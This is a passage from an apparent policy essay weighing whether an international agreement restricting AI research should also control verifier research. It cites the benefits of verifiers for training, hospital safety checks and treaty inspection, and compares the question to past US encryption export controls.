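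Better verifiers can also make a large difference. In the earlier table of imperfect checks, for a teacher that succeeds once in 100 attempts, accepting 1 per cent of wrong answers instead of 10 raised the share of accepted solutions that were right from 9 to 49 per cent. For a frontier developer whose best model usually fails, a better verifier could be worth as much as a better model.

But verifiers also have uses other than training. A hospital could reject a chatbot's dosage mistakes with the same program a developer uses to train the chatbot. A better judge could also help inspectors. Scher proposes that AI systems review companies' code for restricted research, and those systems would need to be accurate and hard to fool. A ban on improving verifiers would make existing models less safe to use and could weaken enforcement of the agreement.

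Cryptography posed a similar problem. According to Scher and colleagues, the United States used its arms-export rules until 1996 to hold back the private development and use of encryption, which protects ordinary communications as well as military ones. They cite this as a precedent for controlling research, but it also shows the risk of treating a protective tool as a weapon.

Some verifier research could fall under the MIRI draft's category of controlled research. The risk is greatest for a judge that can score almost any task and supply rewards to a general model, and much lower for a checker of drug doses or railway signals. Scher suggests that researchers in controlled fields could register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publication, but acknowledges that the later effects of research are hard to predict. A checker for legal citations might work just as well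 on scientific ones, and reviewers might not discover this until after approving its release.
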